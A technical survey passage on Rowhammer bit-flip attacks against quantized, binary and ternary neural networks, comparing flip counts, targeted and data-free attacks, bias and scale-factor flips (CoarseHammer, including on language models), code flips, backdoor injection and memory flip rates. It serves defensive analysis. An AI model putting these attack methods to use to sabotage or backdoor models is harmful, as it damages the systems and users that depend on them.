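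The survey *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2022) describes another ternary design, which represents each value as a string of equally weighted bits and adds values by sorting the 1s to the top. This design tolerated memory-read and arithmetic errors better than the two designs it was compared with, but the test used only MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits.

### Chosen flips

All of these experiments use random faults, and researchers have hardly tested chosen flips on ternary image classifiers. *DeepNcode*, which protects networks by encoding their weights, covers only 4-bit and 8-bit networks because these are the usual targets, according to its conclusion. Tolerating random faults is poor evidence that a network can resist an attacker. A 5% fault rate in a ternary ResNet-18 damages about a million memory elements, whereas Rakin and colleagues broke an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 13 chosen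 flips. Bacellar and colleagues list sparsity as a protection against random flips, but the ResNet-20 that He and colleagues pruned became easier to attack.

The closest thing to a test is the 2-bit ResNet-20 in the *RA-BNN* comparison, which broke after 74 flips, 15 fewer than the network with binary weights. If the team used the quantization formula from its 2019 attack, the largest weight at 2 bits is stored as 1, so the network is ternary and the unused fourth code would mean −2. A count slightly below the binary one fits the arithmetic above, but the 2-bit network also had 2-bit activations, which may have made it harder to break, and the binary count is disputed.

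Packed storage would not slow an attacker down much. For each byte, the attacker can work out which five weights each of the eight possible flips would produce, multiply each weight's change by its gradient, and add up the results. This ranks the flips just as progressive bit search ranks single bits. Because the best flips change several weights at once, packed formats will probably need fewer flips than two-bit ones. A defender can switch to the two-bit format without losing accuracy, because llama.cpp's two formats convert into each other without loss. The two-bit format takes 66 bytes per block of 256 weights instead of 54, or 22% more memory, but the processor handles it faster.

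## Attacks that succeed against binary weights

The flip counts for binary weights, like all flip counts, are upper limits on the number of flips an attack needs, because the searches behind them tried only a tiny share of the possible combinations. A network that keeps its accuracy after 5,000 flips might still lose it to a different set of 50.

To prove that an attack needs at least a certain number of flips, a defender would have to rule out every smaller set of flips. A binary ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which form 36 billion pairs and 3.3 quadrillion triples. At 1,000 tests a second, testing every pair would take more than a year, and testing every triple would take about 100,000 years.

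Upper limits still allow a fair comparison between two networks if the search falls short by the same factor on both. The 19.3-fold gain that He and colleagues found for binary ResNet-20 depends on that assumption, and a targeted attack from the same year suggests the assumption is wrong.

### Where the standard search falls short

Gradients through a sign function can mislead a search for bits to flip, but in a network with binary weights this can only happen if the activations are also binary. The attacker flips stored binary weights, and the gradient with respect to a stored weight does not pass through the sign function that produced it during training. With real-valued activations, no sign function remains in the path, and the gradient is the exact local slope of the loss. It should predict the effect of a flip better than in an 8-bit network, because the flip changes the weight by less.

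Binary activations do hinder the search, which needs a smooth approximation of the sign function and evaluates one flip at a time. The unit described earlier, for example, has a sum of 20 and keeps its output after any nine flips. Because the first nine flips produce no gain, a greedy search flips weights elsewhere and never reaches the tenth, which would reverse the output. The stronger attack by Kundu and colleagues shows how much the standard search can miss.

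A defense can also obstruct an attacker's search without making the network more robust. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* reports that choosing the weights of a single layer at random sharply weakens iterative attacks on a network's inputs. This would be a poor defense against bit flips, because the network has to store the probabilities it draws those weights from, and an attacker can change these multi-bit numbers by large amounts.

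In every kind of network, progressive bit search uses flips on images that the network already gets wrong, because the search tries to raise the loss. The loss for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose earlier flips have cut that probability to 1% for one image, while another image still has 60%. Lowering the first probability to 0.01% raises that image's loss by 4.6 and changes no answer. Lowering the second to 40% may turn a right answer into a wrong one, but raises the loss by only 0.4.

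### Steering images to a chosen class

*T-BFA* uses the same search in reverse. At each step it looks for the flip that most reduces a loss, and the loss measures how far the network is from giving the attacker's answer. If p(c) is the probability the network gives to class c, and t is the attacker's target class, the three variants minimize:

- **N-to-1:** the average of −log p(t) over images of all classes, so that the network puts everything in class t.
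- **1-to-1:** the same average over images of one source class only.
- **1-to-1 stealthy:** the 1-to-1 loss plus the average of −log p(correct class) over images of the other classes, so that the network still classifies those correctly.

On CIFAR-10 the attacker uses 128 images for the N-to-1 attack and 500 images of the source class for the 1-to-1 attack. The stealthy attack needs another 500 images from the other classes. The search stops when the success rate passes 99.99% or stays the same for three rounds.

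The N-to-1 attack took between 4 and 6.8 flips on average against an 8-bit ResNet-20, depending on the target class. In the same study, the standard untargeted search took 28 flips to reduce an 8-bit ResNet-20 to 10.27% accuracy.

As with the grown ResNet-18, the untargeted search must have missed a smaller set of bit flips, because putting every CIFAR-10 image in one class also achieves the untargeted goal.

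The targeted loss probably guides the search better for two reasons. Images already classified as the target class add almost nothing to the loss, so the search concentrates on the rest. The effects of flips also accumulate, because raising the target class's score helps on every image at once. An untargeted search has no single class toward which to push every image, and a flip that pushes one image toward "cat" may undo a flip that pushed it toward "truck".

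The N-to-1 attack loses its advantage on ImageNet, where it took an average of 32.6 flips for ResNet-18 and 21 for ResNet-34. The untargeted search in the 2019 paper took 13 and 11. The targeted goal is much stricter, because a network with 1,000 classes can be wrong about nearly every image without giving the same answer each time. The N-to-1 attack also had only 50 images to work with, while the untargeted search had 256. Neither search is reliably better, so a defender should test with both and use the smaller flip count.

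### Results on clustered, ternary and binary weights

*T-BFA* tested all three variants on ResNet-20 with different kinds of weights. The table shows the average number of flips. The success rate was at least 97.8% in every case.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | N-to-1 | 1-to-1 | 1-to-1 stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 91.9% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit, clustered | 91.29% | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
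| 2-bit | 90.3% | 37.6 | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| Binary | 88.24% | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

The fivefold gain the team reports for binary weights is a fair average of the three ratios, 6.8, 3.9 and 4.4. The twofold gain for clustering holds only for the stealthy attack, where the factor is 2.4. Clustering made almost no difference to the N-to-1 attack, and the 1-to-1 attack needed fewer flips with clustering than without it.

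The table also shows why these counts are upper limits on the flips an attack needs. The stealthy attack took fewer flips than the 1-to-1 attack on the 8-bit and binary networks, even though it has to meet the same goal and also spare the other classes. Its slightly lower success rate (99.2% and 98.4%, against 100%) may explain the difference. If not, the 1-to-1 search missed a smaller set of flips that would have worked.

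The binary result is the most important one for defenders. The N-to-1 team took its CIFAR-10 models from He and colleagues, and the clean accuracies of its 8-bit and binary networks are within 0.15 points of the published ones. He and colleagues counted 541.2 flips for binary ResNet-20 with the untargeted search, while the N-to-1 attack reduced a nearly identical network to 10% accuracy with 35.5. For the 8-bit network, the count fell only from 28.0 to 5.2. The gain from binary weights therefore shrinks from 19.3 times to 6.8 times, because the untargeted search is much less efficient relative to the N-to-1 attack on the binary network than on the 8-bit one.

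Clustering's gain falls from 2.1 times to 1.1 times in the same comparison, though the two networks clearly differ (90.02% clean accuracy in He's dissertation, 91.29% here). Breaking the clustered network took only a sixth as many N-to-1 flips as breaking the binary one, which fits the earlier explanation that the penalty leaves a few weights near zero. More than 90% of the N-to-1 flips fell in the last layer, where each class has only 64 weights and the attacker needs only a few small ones.

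Özdenizci and Legenstein report 74.9 flips for the same attack on a clustered ResNet-20, nearly nine times the 8.6 in the table. The choice of classes could explain part of the difference, because the 1-to-1 count on the undefended network ranged from 1 to 7.4 depending on the class pair. The strength of clustering may also have differed.

The 2-bit row is a better test of ternary weights than the 2-bit network in the *RA-BNN* comparison, whose activations were also cut to two bits. *T-BFA* used the 2019 quantization formula, so its 2-bit weights are ternary. The 2-bit network was as hard to attack as the binary one, and its clean accuracy was two points higher. At 4 bits the N-to-1 attack needed only 4.4 flips, so nearly all the gain comes from the last step down in precision, as it did in He's experiments. The result covers only one pair of classes, and the 2-bit network takes twice the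 memory of the binary one.

### A ceiling set by the last layer

The figure of 35.5 flips has a simple possible explanation, which also puts a limit on how much protection binary weights can give. ResNet-20's last layer computes each class score from the same 64 inputs. These inputs are averages of values that have passed through ReLU, so they are never negative. With binary weights, the score of class c is

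s_c = a · (±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x₆₄),

which can never exceed a · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₄). A class whose 64 signs are all positive reaches that maximum on every image, and no other class can beat it, apart from the small bias terms added to each score. Steering every image to one class therefore never takes more than 64 flips. If half of the class's signs are already positive, it takes 32, close to the 35.5 that the attack needed.

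An 8-bit last layer has no such ceiling in practice, because flipping the top bits of a few weights is enough to outweigh all the others. For ternary weights the ceiling is also 64, since one flip turns either 0 or −1 into +1 in two's complement.

The argument holds for any network with a binary last layer and non-negative inputs to it, however many classes it has. ResNet-18 has 512 such inputs, so with binary weights alone, an attack on it never needs more than 512 flips, even on ImageNet. The VGG-11 commonly used for CIFAR-10 also feeds 512 non-negative values into its last layer, and its size fits He's count of 9.8 million weights. If this is the network He used, the 7,874 flips in his table are at least 15 times as many as necessary, and the gain over the 8-bit network is at most 31-fold rather than 480-fold.

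The ceiling on the number of flips needed no longer holds if the last layer's inputs can be negative, as they can when a network normalizes them just before that layer. The 2021 *RA-BNN* preprint reports 529 flips for a targeted attack on a complete binary ResNet-20. If that network's last layer receives only non-negative inputs, 64 flips would have been enough. Anyone with the trained model could check the sign of those inputs in minutes.

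In *T-BFA*'s experiment, protecting the last layer did not stop any of the three attack variants and added fewer than 30 flips to the number they needed. *T-BFA* does not report separate results for binary weights, but the protection should help more there, because the attacker would have to work through filters that each flip changes only slightly. It would also take little memory, since all 640 weights in a binary ResNet-20's last layer fit in 80 bytes.

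### Choosing flips without data

T-BFA needs images and gradients, but Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) showed in *No Data, No Optimization* that an attacker can often do without both. Their Deep Neural Lesion attack reverses the signs of the largest weights in a network's first ten layers, with at most one flip per filter. A variant refines the ranking of weights with a single pass of random noise through the network. The ten-flip result on a binary network mentioned earlier comes from the 2026 revision, titled *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*.

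The ranking follows from a standard approximation. At the end of training the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of a small change in a weight depends mainly on the curvature H of the loss. Reversing the sign of a weight w changes it by 2w, which raises the loss by about

½ · H · (2w)² = 2Hw².

If the curvature is similar across a layer, flipping the largest weights does the most damage. The reason for restricting flips to early layers is empirical. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier, five flips among the largest weights of the whole network cut accuracy by less than 1%, because those weights are in late layers, while five flips in the first ten layers cut it by more than 99%.

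The limit of one flip per filter prevents flips from cancelling each other out. Two flips in MobileNetV3-Large removed 81% of its accuracy. A third flip in the same filter as an earlier one reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, while a third flip in a different filter raised it to 94%.

These results also support the upper-limit argument for ordinary networks. In the ImageNet results from Galil and colleagues, no method was best on all three networks. On VGG-11, progressive bit search needed 17 flips, more than five times the three needed by their data-free attack, and the one-pass variant of that attack needed two. On ResNet-50, progressive bit search needed five flips, the data-free attack eight and the one-pass variant one. On AlexNet, 17 flips did slightly more damage when selected by progressive bit search.

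### Ten flips against a binary ResNet-18

By this logic, binary weights should weaken the attack. All the weights in a binary layer have the same size, so ranking them by size doesn't help the attacker choose among them. Each flip should also do less damage. In the earlier example of a layer with 100,000 normally distributed weights, the largest weight is about 5.5 times the average size. Predicted damage grows with the square of the weight, so flipping the largest weight's sign should do about 30 times as much damage as flipping a binary weight, if the curvature is the same.

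Galil and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked a binarized ResNet-18 that they had built with *RA-BNN*'s recipe. The table compares its relative loss, the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed, with that of the ordinary ResNet-18 from their ImageNet tests.

| Flips | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Binarized ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 0.14% |
| 2 | 22.3% | 12.90% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 60.71% |
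| 5 | 41.9% | 90.35% |
| 10 | 70.6% | 96.50% |

The binarized network did better after one or two flips but much worse after three or more. Galil and colleagues conclude that binarization alone offers negligible protection. *RA-BNN*'s three binary versions of ResNet-18 withstood 157, 666 and more than 5,000 untargeted flips on CIFAR-10.

The passage that reports the ten-flip result does not state the dataset, the clean accuracy, the layers hit or whether the activations were binary. The dataset is most likely ImageNet, which the paper uses in its other tests of ResNet-18. It is almost certainly not CIFAR-10, because a broken CIFAR-10 classifier still gets about 10% of images right. A network that starts near 93% can therefore normally lose no more than 89% of its accuracy, whereas a loss of 96.50% would leave it at 3%, far below chance. If Galil and colleagues attacked a network like *RA-BNN*'s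 complete binary ResNet-18, ten flips left it with an accuracy of about 1.8%, less than the 4.3% that remained after 5,000 flips in the *RA-BNN* test.

Better bit selection can hardly explain a gap that large, because there is no basis for ranking one bit above another. In a binary first layer for ImageNet, each filter has 147 weights, and flipping one changes the filter's sum by at most 1.4% of its maximum. Ten flips in ten different filters would slightly distort 10 of the layer's 64 output maps.

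More likely, some of the flipped weights were not binary. If the rebuilt ResNet-18 kept its first layer in full precision, as many binary networks do, that layer's largest weights would probably top the ranking, and the attack would have flipped bits there. The result would then show that one full-precision early layer can undo the protection from binarizing all the others, which is a useful warning but not the paper's conclusion.

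The attack may also have ranked the wrong numbers. A model saved straight from training contains real-valued copies of its weights instead of their signs. Ranking these copies by size would favor weights whose signs became most firmly settled during training, and those weights could be more important than average. An attacker who sees only the deployed signs could not rank them this way. But each flip would still change a weight by only twice the scale factor, so this explanation requires very small changes to have a very large effect.

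A list of the ten flipped weights, with the layer and precision of each, would probably resolve this conflict. Repeating the attack on a network with binary weights in every layer would test the defense itself. Until someone does either, a defender who relies on binary weights should at least confirm that the first layer's weights are binary too.

Galil and colleagues also propose a defense that would be harder to apply to binary weights. They protected the sign bits of the largest weights in 16 fragile networks and then flipped 100,000 random signs. Protecting a small share of the largest weights prevented much of the damage, while protecting a random 20% barely helped. The weights in a binary layer all have the same magnitude, so a defender would need gradients or direct tests to decide which ones to protect.

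## Parameters and code that stay vulnerable

The flip counts so far come almost entirely from attacks on weights. A network with binary or ternary weights also keeps some numbers in 16 or 32 bits: the biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums), the normalization values that rescale a layer's outputs, and the scale factors. Many designs also keep the first and last layers in higher precision. Shrinking the other weights doesn't protect any of these values or the program that runs the network, which also sits in memory.

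Designers keep these parameters at high precision because rounding them lowers accuracy and they take up little space. *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024) found that they made up 0.3% to 4.1% of the file in seven 8-bit models.

### One flip in a bias

In integer arithmetic, each layer multiplies small integers and adds up the products in a 32-bit accumulator. The bias is a 32-bit integer in the same units, so the layer can add it directly. If one unit stands for a real value of s, flipping bit k of the bias changes it by

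±s · 2^k,

whatever its value was. Unlike a weight flip, a bias flip has no input to weaken it, and a convolutional layer adds the bias to every output of its channel, on every image.

The jump matters more with narrow weights, because the rest of the sum cannot grow as large. In a filter with 576 inputs, each an integer of at most 127, 8-bit weights let the rest of the sum reach 576 × 127 × 127, or about 9.3 million units. Flipping any of the top eight bits of the bias changes the total by more than that. With binary or ternary weights, the rest of the sum can reach only 576 × 127, or about 73,000 units, and flipping any of the top 15 bits of the bias exceeds it.

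Flipping a single bit of a last-layer bias can make a network assign practically every image to one class. The ceiling of 64 flips for a ResNet-20 with a binary last layer left out the biases. If the 64 inputs lie between 0 and 127, two class scores can differ by at most 2 × 64 × 127 = 16,256 before biases are added. Flipping any of bits 15 to 30 of one class's bias from 0 to 1 adds at least 32,768 to that class's score. A small non-negative bias has a 0 in all 16 of these positions, so flipping any one of half its bits has this effect. In a small negative bias those bits are 1, and flipping one only stops the network from choosing that class. This applies only if the last layer has 32-bit biases, which a defender can easily check.

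### CoarseHammer

Abumandour and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack called CoarseHammer. The attacker works out from the network's architecture which tensors (arrays of parameters) are stored in high precision, then flips random bits in them. The attacker does not need the network's weights, gradients or data.

The team first measured the effect of single bit flips in six 8-bit image and audio networks. They flipped one random bit in a tensor, recorded the squared change in the network's output scores, and averaged 200 trials per tensor. Depending on the network, the squared change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median weight tensor, which means the scores themselves moved roughly 8 to 110 times as far. In ResNet18, the median flip in a high-precision tensor changed 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth and lowered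 accuracy by 75 points, while the median flip in a weight changed 1% of them by that much and did not lower accuracy.

They then attacked these six networks and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, assuming that every chosen bit flips. The limit was 32 flips for the six smaller networks and 64 for the language models. Each of the ten models fell to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, and each of the six smaller networks did so in at least 89.8%. The median successful run took 14 flips on ResNet50, the hardest of the six to break, and 24 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hardest language model. On four of the six, random flips in the high-precision tensors reduced accuracy to chance after a median of 2 to 4 flips, while progressive bit search needed 6 to 19 flips in the weights even with full knowledge of the model.

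Abumandour's thesis, which tested an early form of the attack, reports higher counts, with medians of 7 flips for ResNet-8, 10 for the speech network DS-CNN and 14 for DenseNet121. Part of the gap may come from the definition of success. A broken classifier often puts everything in one class, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the test images. The 2026 paper's definition put chance accuracy on its CIFAR-10 sample at 11.2%, and a strict threshold of 10% would reject many such runs. The definition can't explain the result for ResNet-50, which the thesis never reduced to random guessing in a practical number of flips. Only 52.8% of the ResNet-50 runs lost at least a tenth of their accuracy after 32 flips. The thesis used a network with 84.5% clean accuracy and the later paper used one with 96.1%, so the two networks may differ in how much they rely on their biases.

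Narrower weights did not help against CoarseHammer. The attack succeeded in 98.1% of runs on a ResNet8 with 6-bit weights and 98.7% with 4-bit weights. The rates were 97.1% and 94.6% for ResNet18, and 96% in both a 6-bit and a 4-bit format for Llama-3.2-3B. The biases and normalization weights stayed the same size, so the attacker had the same targets.

Retraining the network during the attack helped only partly. The attack flipped up to four bits per epoch while each of the six networks trained for 50 epochs. Accuracy still fell to chance in every run on four of the networks, and average accuracy on ResNet18 and ResNet50 fell from about 95% to 16.4% and 24.6%, respectively.

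### What carries over to binary and ternary weights

None of these tests included binary or ternary weights. Abumandour and colleagues note that binarization leaves CoarseHammer's targets unchanged, because binarizing them as well would reduce accuracy too much.

There is little reason to expect a different result for networks with real-valued activations. CoarseHammer finds its targets by their precision and size, and binarizing the weights changes neither. By the arithmetic above, a flip in a 32-bit bias is more likely to overwhelm a binary layer than an 8-bit layer. In language models, the main targets are normalization weights, each of which multiplies one channel at every position in the text. A ternary model that stores these weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers has the same weakness.

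Binary activations should limit the damage from bit flips in biases. In a complete binary network, a bias only shifts the threshold at which a unit switches between +1 and −1. Even a huge shift can only hold one channel at a constant value, so the attacker would have to disable many channels. The last layer has no threshold after it, so its biases would remain the obvious target.

Binarization increases the share of random bit flips that hit high-precision parameters. These parameters hold between 0.2% and 9.7% of the parameter bits in the six 8-bit networks. Shrinking every 8-bit weight to one bit would raise those shares to about 1.6% and 46%. The higher figures are for DS-CNN, so nearly half of the random flips in a binary version of it would hit a 32-bit parameter.

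### Scale factors

Unlike a bias, which affects one channel, a scale factor can affect a whole layer. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) flipped the top bit of each layer's scale factor, one layer at a time, in 8-bit ResNets for ImageNet. More than half of the flips in ResNet-18 and 35% of those in ResNet-50 reduced the network to random guessing. Layers near the input were the most sensitive.

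The network in this experiment divides each sum by an 8-bit integer factor before passing it on. In one example, the flip changes a factor from 134 to 6, which makes the outputs about 22 times as large and pushes most of them to the limits of the 8-bit range. A floating-point factor can change much more. If a binary layer stores its scale factor of 0.15 as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies every weight in the layer by 2^128.

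Bacellar and colleagues rank binary weights as the format most resistant to random flips, but their formula assumes weights of exactly +1 and −1. Adding a shared scale factor brings back the failure they describe for ordinary quantized layers, where a rare flip distorts every output at once. They show that protecting the shared values makes the errors small and local again.

Gongye and Fei point out that some binary networks need no scale factor. If a sign function directly follows the layer, multiplying the sum by a positive scale factor *a* doesn't affect the output. But if normalization first subtracts a mean μ, each unit in effect compares its unscaled sum with μ/*a*. A flip that makes *a* tiny pushes this threshold outside the range of possible sums in every channel, so the layer produces the same output for every image. A designer can avoid this by precomputing the thresholds and storing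 them as small integers. With 576 inputs of +1 or −1, a threshold fits in 11 bits, and a flip in it affects only one channel.

### Protecting the small tensors

The usual reply is that these numbers are few enough to protect with little overhead. Abumandour tested this by storing three copies of every high-precision tensor. Each time the network reads a value, it checks all three copies, takes the majority and overwrites any copy that differs. Abumandour spread 32 random flips over the three copies and counted the runs that lost at least a tenth of their accuracy.

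| 8-bit network | High-precision data | Runs damaged, one copy | Runs damaged, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 1.4 KB | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| DS-CNN | 2.3 KB | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| AutoEncoder | 6.5 KB | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| MobileNetV1 | 10.6 KB | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 41 KB | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 111.3 KB | 52.8% | 0.0% |

In a simulation of a small processor, the copies slowed the networks by 0.3% on average and 1.36% at worst. They added at most 8.2% to the size of the model file.

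Majority voting over three copies works against random flips because they rarely hit the same bit in two copies. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs only two flips to outvote the third copy, though hitting chosen bits is much harder in real memory. With five copies, the attacker would need three flips.

Copying the high-precision tensors adds proportionally more memory to a binary network because its other weights take up less space. Two extra copies would add about 92% to the parameter memory of a binary DS-CNN, but only about 3% for the network with the smallest share of high-precision bits. Even the larger increase is under 5 KB, so memory is rarely a good reason to leave these tensors unprotected. Copying the first and last layers also takes little memory in small networks. In ResNet-20 these layers have 1,072 weights together, and two extra 8-bit copies would take about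 2 KB, compared with 34 KB for the whole network in binary form.

Copying the small tensors does not protect the weights, as the thesis acknowledges. Binary weights and copied tensors would each protect what the other leaves vulnerable, but neither the thesis nor the CoarseHammer paper tested them together.

Clipping activations to their normal range is a weaker remedy. Abumandour and colleagues found that it left CoarseHammer's success rate unchanged on all six networks. Integer inference already clips each output to an 8-bit range, and a flipped bias holds its channel at the end of that range, which is still an allowed value. Stricter per-channel limits lowered the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the other five networks still failed in at least 96.8% of runs.

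### Flips in the program

An attacker can also leave the parameters alone and change the instructions that process them. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that a compiler had turned into standalone programs. They searched the code of 16 such programs for bits that ruin the network when flipped alone, and found an average of 16,599 per program. In the image classifiers, they counted bits that reduced the network to random guessing, which made up 0.52% to 3.14% of the code. In an image generator, they judged the damage by how much the pictures changed, and the share was 7.54%.

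In one example, a program divides a layer's work among threads. An instruction compares each thread's number with a limit so that surplus threads exit early. Flipping one bit makes the instruction compare a memory address with the limit instead of the thread's number. The address is always larger, so every thread exits and the layer computes nothing.

The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because many of the fatal bits depend only on the network's structure. Chen and colleagues trained ten substitute networks of the same structure on random noise and kept the bits that were fatal in all of them. About 70% of these bits were also fatal in the victim network, compared with 2% of randomly chosen bits. Using Rowhammer on real memory, they reduced nine programs to random guessing with an average of 1.4 flips. The three quantized networks among them needed 1.4 to 1.6 flips.

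Quantization reduced the share of code bits that were fatal, but it also made the programs longer, so each quantized network still had more than 11,000 fatal bits. *BITSHIELD*, a defense paper by Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), concludes that binarizing a network can hardly protect it from such flips. Neither paper tested binary weights, but the conclusion is sound for flips that skip a layer or send its results to the wrong address, because a binary network also has loops and addresses. The conclusion is less certain for flips that shift data by a few bytes. In one case such a shift turned 0.69 into about 170 million, which can't happen where the data consist only of signs.

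An attacker may also flip a bit in library code that many programs share. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents FrameFlip, an attack that needs one flip and works regardless of which model the victim runs. According to *ObfusBFA* (2025), a flip in a shared mathematics library such as OpenBLAS can corrupt every neural network application that relies on it. A binary network is unaffected by this flip only if it uses its own routines for every layer, including any that remain in higher precision.

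One bit flip can disable a check that compares the code's checksum with a stored value. *BITSHIELD* instead monitors the network's internal behavior and uses the code's checksum as a key in the monitoring calculation, so a flip that changes the code makes the key wrong and triggers an alarm. In tests against attackers with full knowledge of the system, this stopped 97.51% of attempts and slowed the programs by 2.47% on average. It protects both weights and code, but only in compiled programs, so it doesn't cover models that run in PyTorch or llama.cpp.

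## How many flips an attacker can make in real memory

Most of the flip counts above come from simulations in which every chosen bit flips. In real memory, the attacker needs a cell at the chosen bit's exact location that can flip in the right direction. A network that breaks after 500 flips is safe only if the attacker can't make that many, so a flip count means little without an estimate of how many flips are feasible. That estimate depends on whether it counts raw flips, which happen anywhere in the hammered memory, or chosen flips, which hit particular bits of the victim's data and are much harder to get.

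### Where the limit of 5,000 comes from

Rakin and colleagues stopped their attacks on RA-BNN at 5,000 flips because they considered a larger number practically impossible. They cite an attack that took about 95 hours to flip 91 bits. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take about seven months.

The cited numbers mean something else. In *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (2017), Gruss, Lipp and colleagues attacked sudo, the Linux program that grants administrator rights after checking a password. They had found 29 bits in the program that each disable the check when flipped. Their attack has three stages:

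1. Hammer memory and record places where one of the 29 bits could flip. Finding 91 such places takes 26.1 hours.
2. Make the operating system reload that part of sudo, which puts it in a new place each time, until it lands on one of the 91. This takes 69.4 hours.
3. Hammer that place for a few milliseconds to flip one bit.

The 95 hours is therefore the time needed for one chosen flip, not 91. It is a calculated figure, based on 91 places because that number minimizes the expected total time. The attackers used SGX, Intel's system for protected code, to hide their own code from detection, although Rakin and colleagues describe it as a defense that the attack had to get around.

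Raw flips came much faster. Only 29 of the 65,536 combinations of position and direction in a page of memory were useful, or 1 in 2,260, yet the search found a useful flip about every 17 minutes. That implies about 2.2 raw flips per second, or 5,000 in 38 minutes. On a server with a slower processor and a doubled refresh rate, the same team saw only three flips in eight hours. At that rate 5,000 would take a year and a half, so seven months is neither a minimum nor a maximum. The single flip in sudo gave the attackers full control of the machine, so they could have overwritten every weight of any model on it.

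### Flip rates on current memory

Gruss and colleagues assumed memory without built-in Rowhammer protection. Most newer chips track heavily accessed rows and refresh their neighbors early. Attackers get around this by also accessing decoy rows to divert the tracker. How well the protection works depends on the access pattern. On one DDR4 module that *PuDHammer* (2025) tested, it removed 99.89% of ordinary Rowhammer flips on average, but only 15.62% of those from a method that activates several rows at once.

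Estimates of how many flips an attacker can make can go out of date quickly, as they did for graphics memory. *GPUHammer* (2025), the first Rowhammer attack on a graphics card, produced about 16 flips per gigabyte on an NVIDIA A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same card model. Earlier attacks accessed decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target, but *GPUThor* accesses the target's neighbors far more often without the tracker detecting it. With error correction off, 96 hours of hammering produced between 18,000 and 94,000 flips on each of four graphics cards.

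| Memory | Raw flip rate | Time for 5,000 flips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4, desktop | about 2.2 per second | 38 minutes | Gruss and colleagues |
| DDR4, server | 3 in 8 hours | 18 months | Gruss and colleagues |
| GDDR6, best earlier attack | 20 per hour | 10 days | Lin and colleagues |
| GDDR6, NVIDIA A4000 | 838 per hour | 6 hours | Lin and colleagues |
| GDDR6, NVIDIA A5000 | 3,584 per hour | 1.4 hours | Lin and colleagues |

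The A4000 and A5000 rates are for the data pattern that worked best on each card.

For newer DDR4 systems, the best available figures give the share of bits that can flip, not how fast they flip. Abumandour and colleagues cite tests of 40 DDR4 modules with Blacksmith, a tool that searches for access patterns that evade the protection. The modules flipped between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits, with a median of 33. Lin and colleagues cite the same work for a worst case of 550,000 flips per gigabyte, or 64 per million bits. The figure of 2,065 is about thirty times higher, probably because it covers only the rows that the test hammered. Even at the median rate, a gigabyte would contain about 280,000 flippable bits.

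DDR5 is harder to attack. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, found that its protection leaves considerably fewer gaps, spread over many refresh intervals. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that their attack still worked on 15 SK Hynix devices and took control of a machine in less than two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the team tested only one AMD platform. An attacker who can take control of the machine doesn't need hundreds of flips in the weights, because a few flips elsewhere give access to all of them.

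Error-correcting memory affects these attacks more than binary weights do. On the cards that Lin and colleagues tested, it repairs one flip per 16-byte block and detects two, but it can miss three. Among roughly 189,000 flips, they found 387 cases of two flips in the same block and two cases of three. An attacker could therefore rarely change chosen weights unnoticed. But a detected pair makes the card unusable until someone resets it, and with error correction on, the A6000 failed this way about once per hour. The team also took control of the machine with error correction on.

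### One chosen flip per page

The operating system allocates memory in pages of 4 KiB, or 32,768 bits, and each page occupies a physical slot called a frame. To flip a chosen bit, the attacker first hammers their own memory to find a frame with a flippable cell at that bit's position in the page. They then release the frame so that the victim's page is placed in it, and hammer again.

*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* calculates an attacker's chance of finding a memory frame with flippable cells at the chosen bit positions after searching 128 MB, which took 94 minutes. Assuming 34 flippable cells per frame, the search almost certainly finds a frame for any one bit, but the chance falls to 3% for two bits in the same page and 0.003% for three. The assumption favors the attacker, since the team found 381,962 flips in that buffer, an average of only 12 per frame. However,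 the team's most vulnerable DDR4 module averaged 109 flips per page, for which the same formula gives a 30% chance for two bits.

The team concluded that an attacker can count on about one chosen flip per page, a limit that defeats many attacks that work in simulation. One earlier backdoor attack needed 44 flips in an 8-bit ResNet-20, all in the last layer, which fits in one page. Only one of those flips was feasible, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 95.4% to 4.7%. The team's own attack is designed to pick at most one bit per page. It needed ten flips, and the backdoor worked on 92.7% of images. For an 8-bit ResNet-50, it chose 1,475 bits and found matching cells for nearly all of them. After the search, hammering takes about 0.4 seconds per bit, so that many flips would take about ten minutes.

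The limit of one flip per page helps protect small binary models because they fill few pages. The team's attack on an 8-bit ResNet-32 used 95 flips across 116 pages. The binary version occupies 65 pages, and 65 flips are too few for the backdoor, so the team calls binarization an effective defense against its attack. The binary version was probably not fully packed, since the network's weights take up 3.7 million bits at 8 bits each and would fit in about 15 pages at one bit each. Full packing would lower the limit on flips much further. Clustering gives no such protection, because the weights keep their eight bits. With 112 flips against a clustered ResNet-32, the attack reached either a 43.4% backdoor success rate with clean accuracy near 90%, or 98.5% with clean accuracy of 9.9%.

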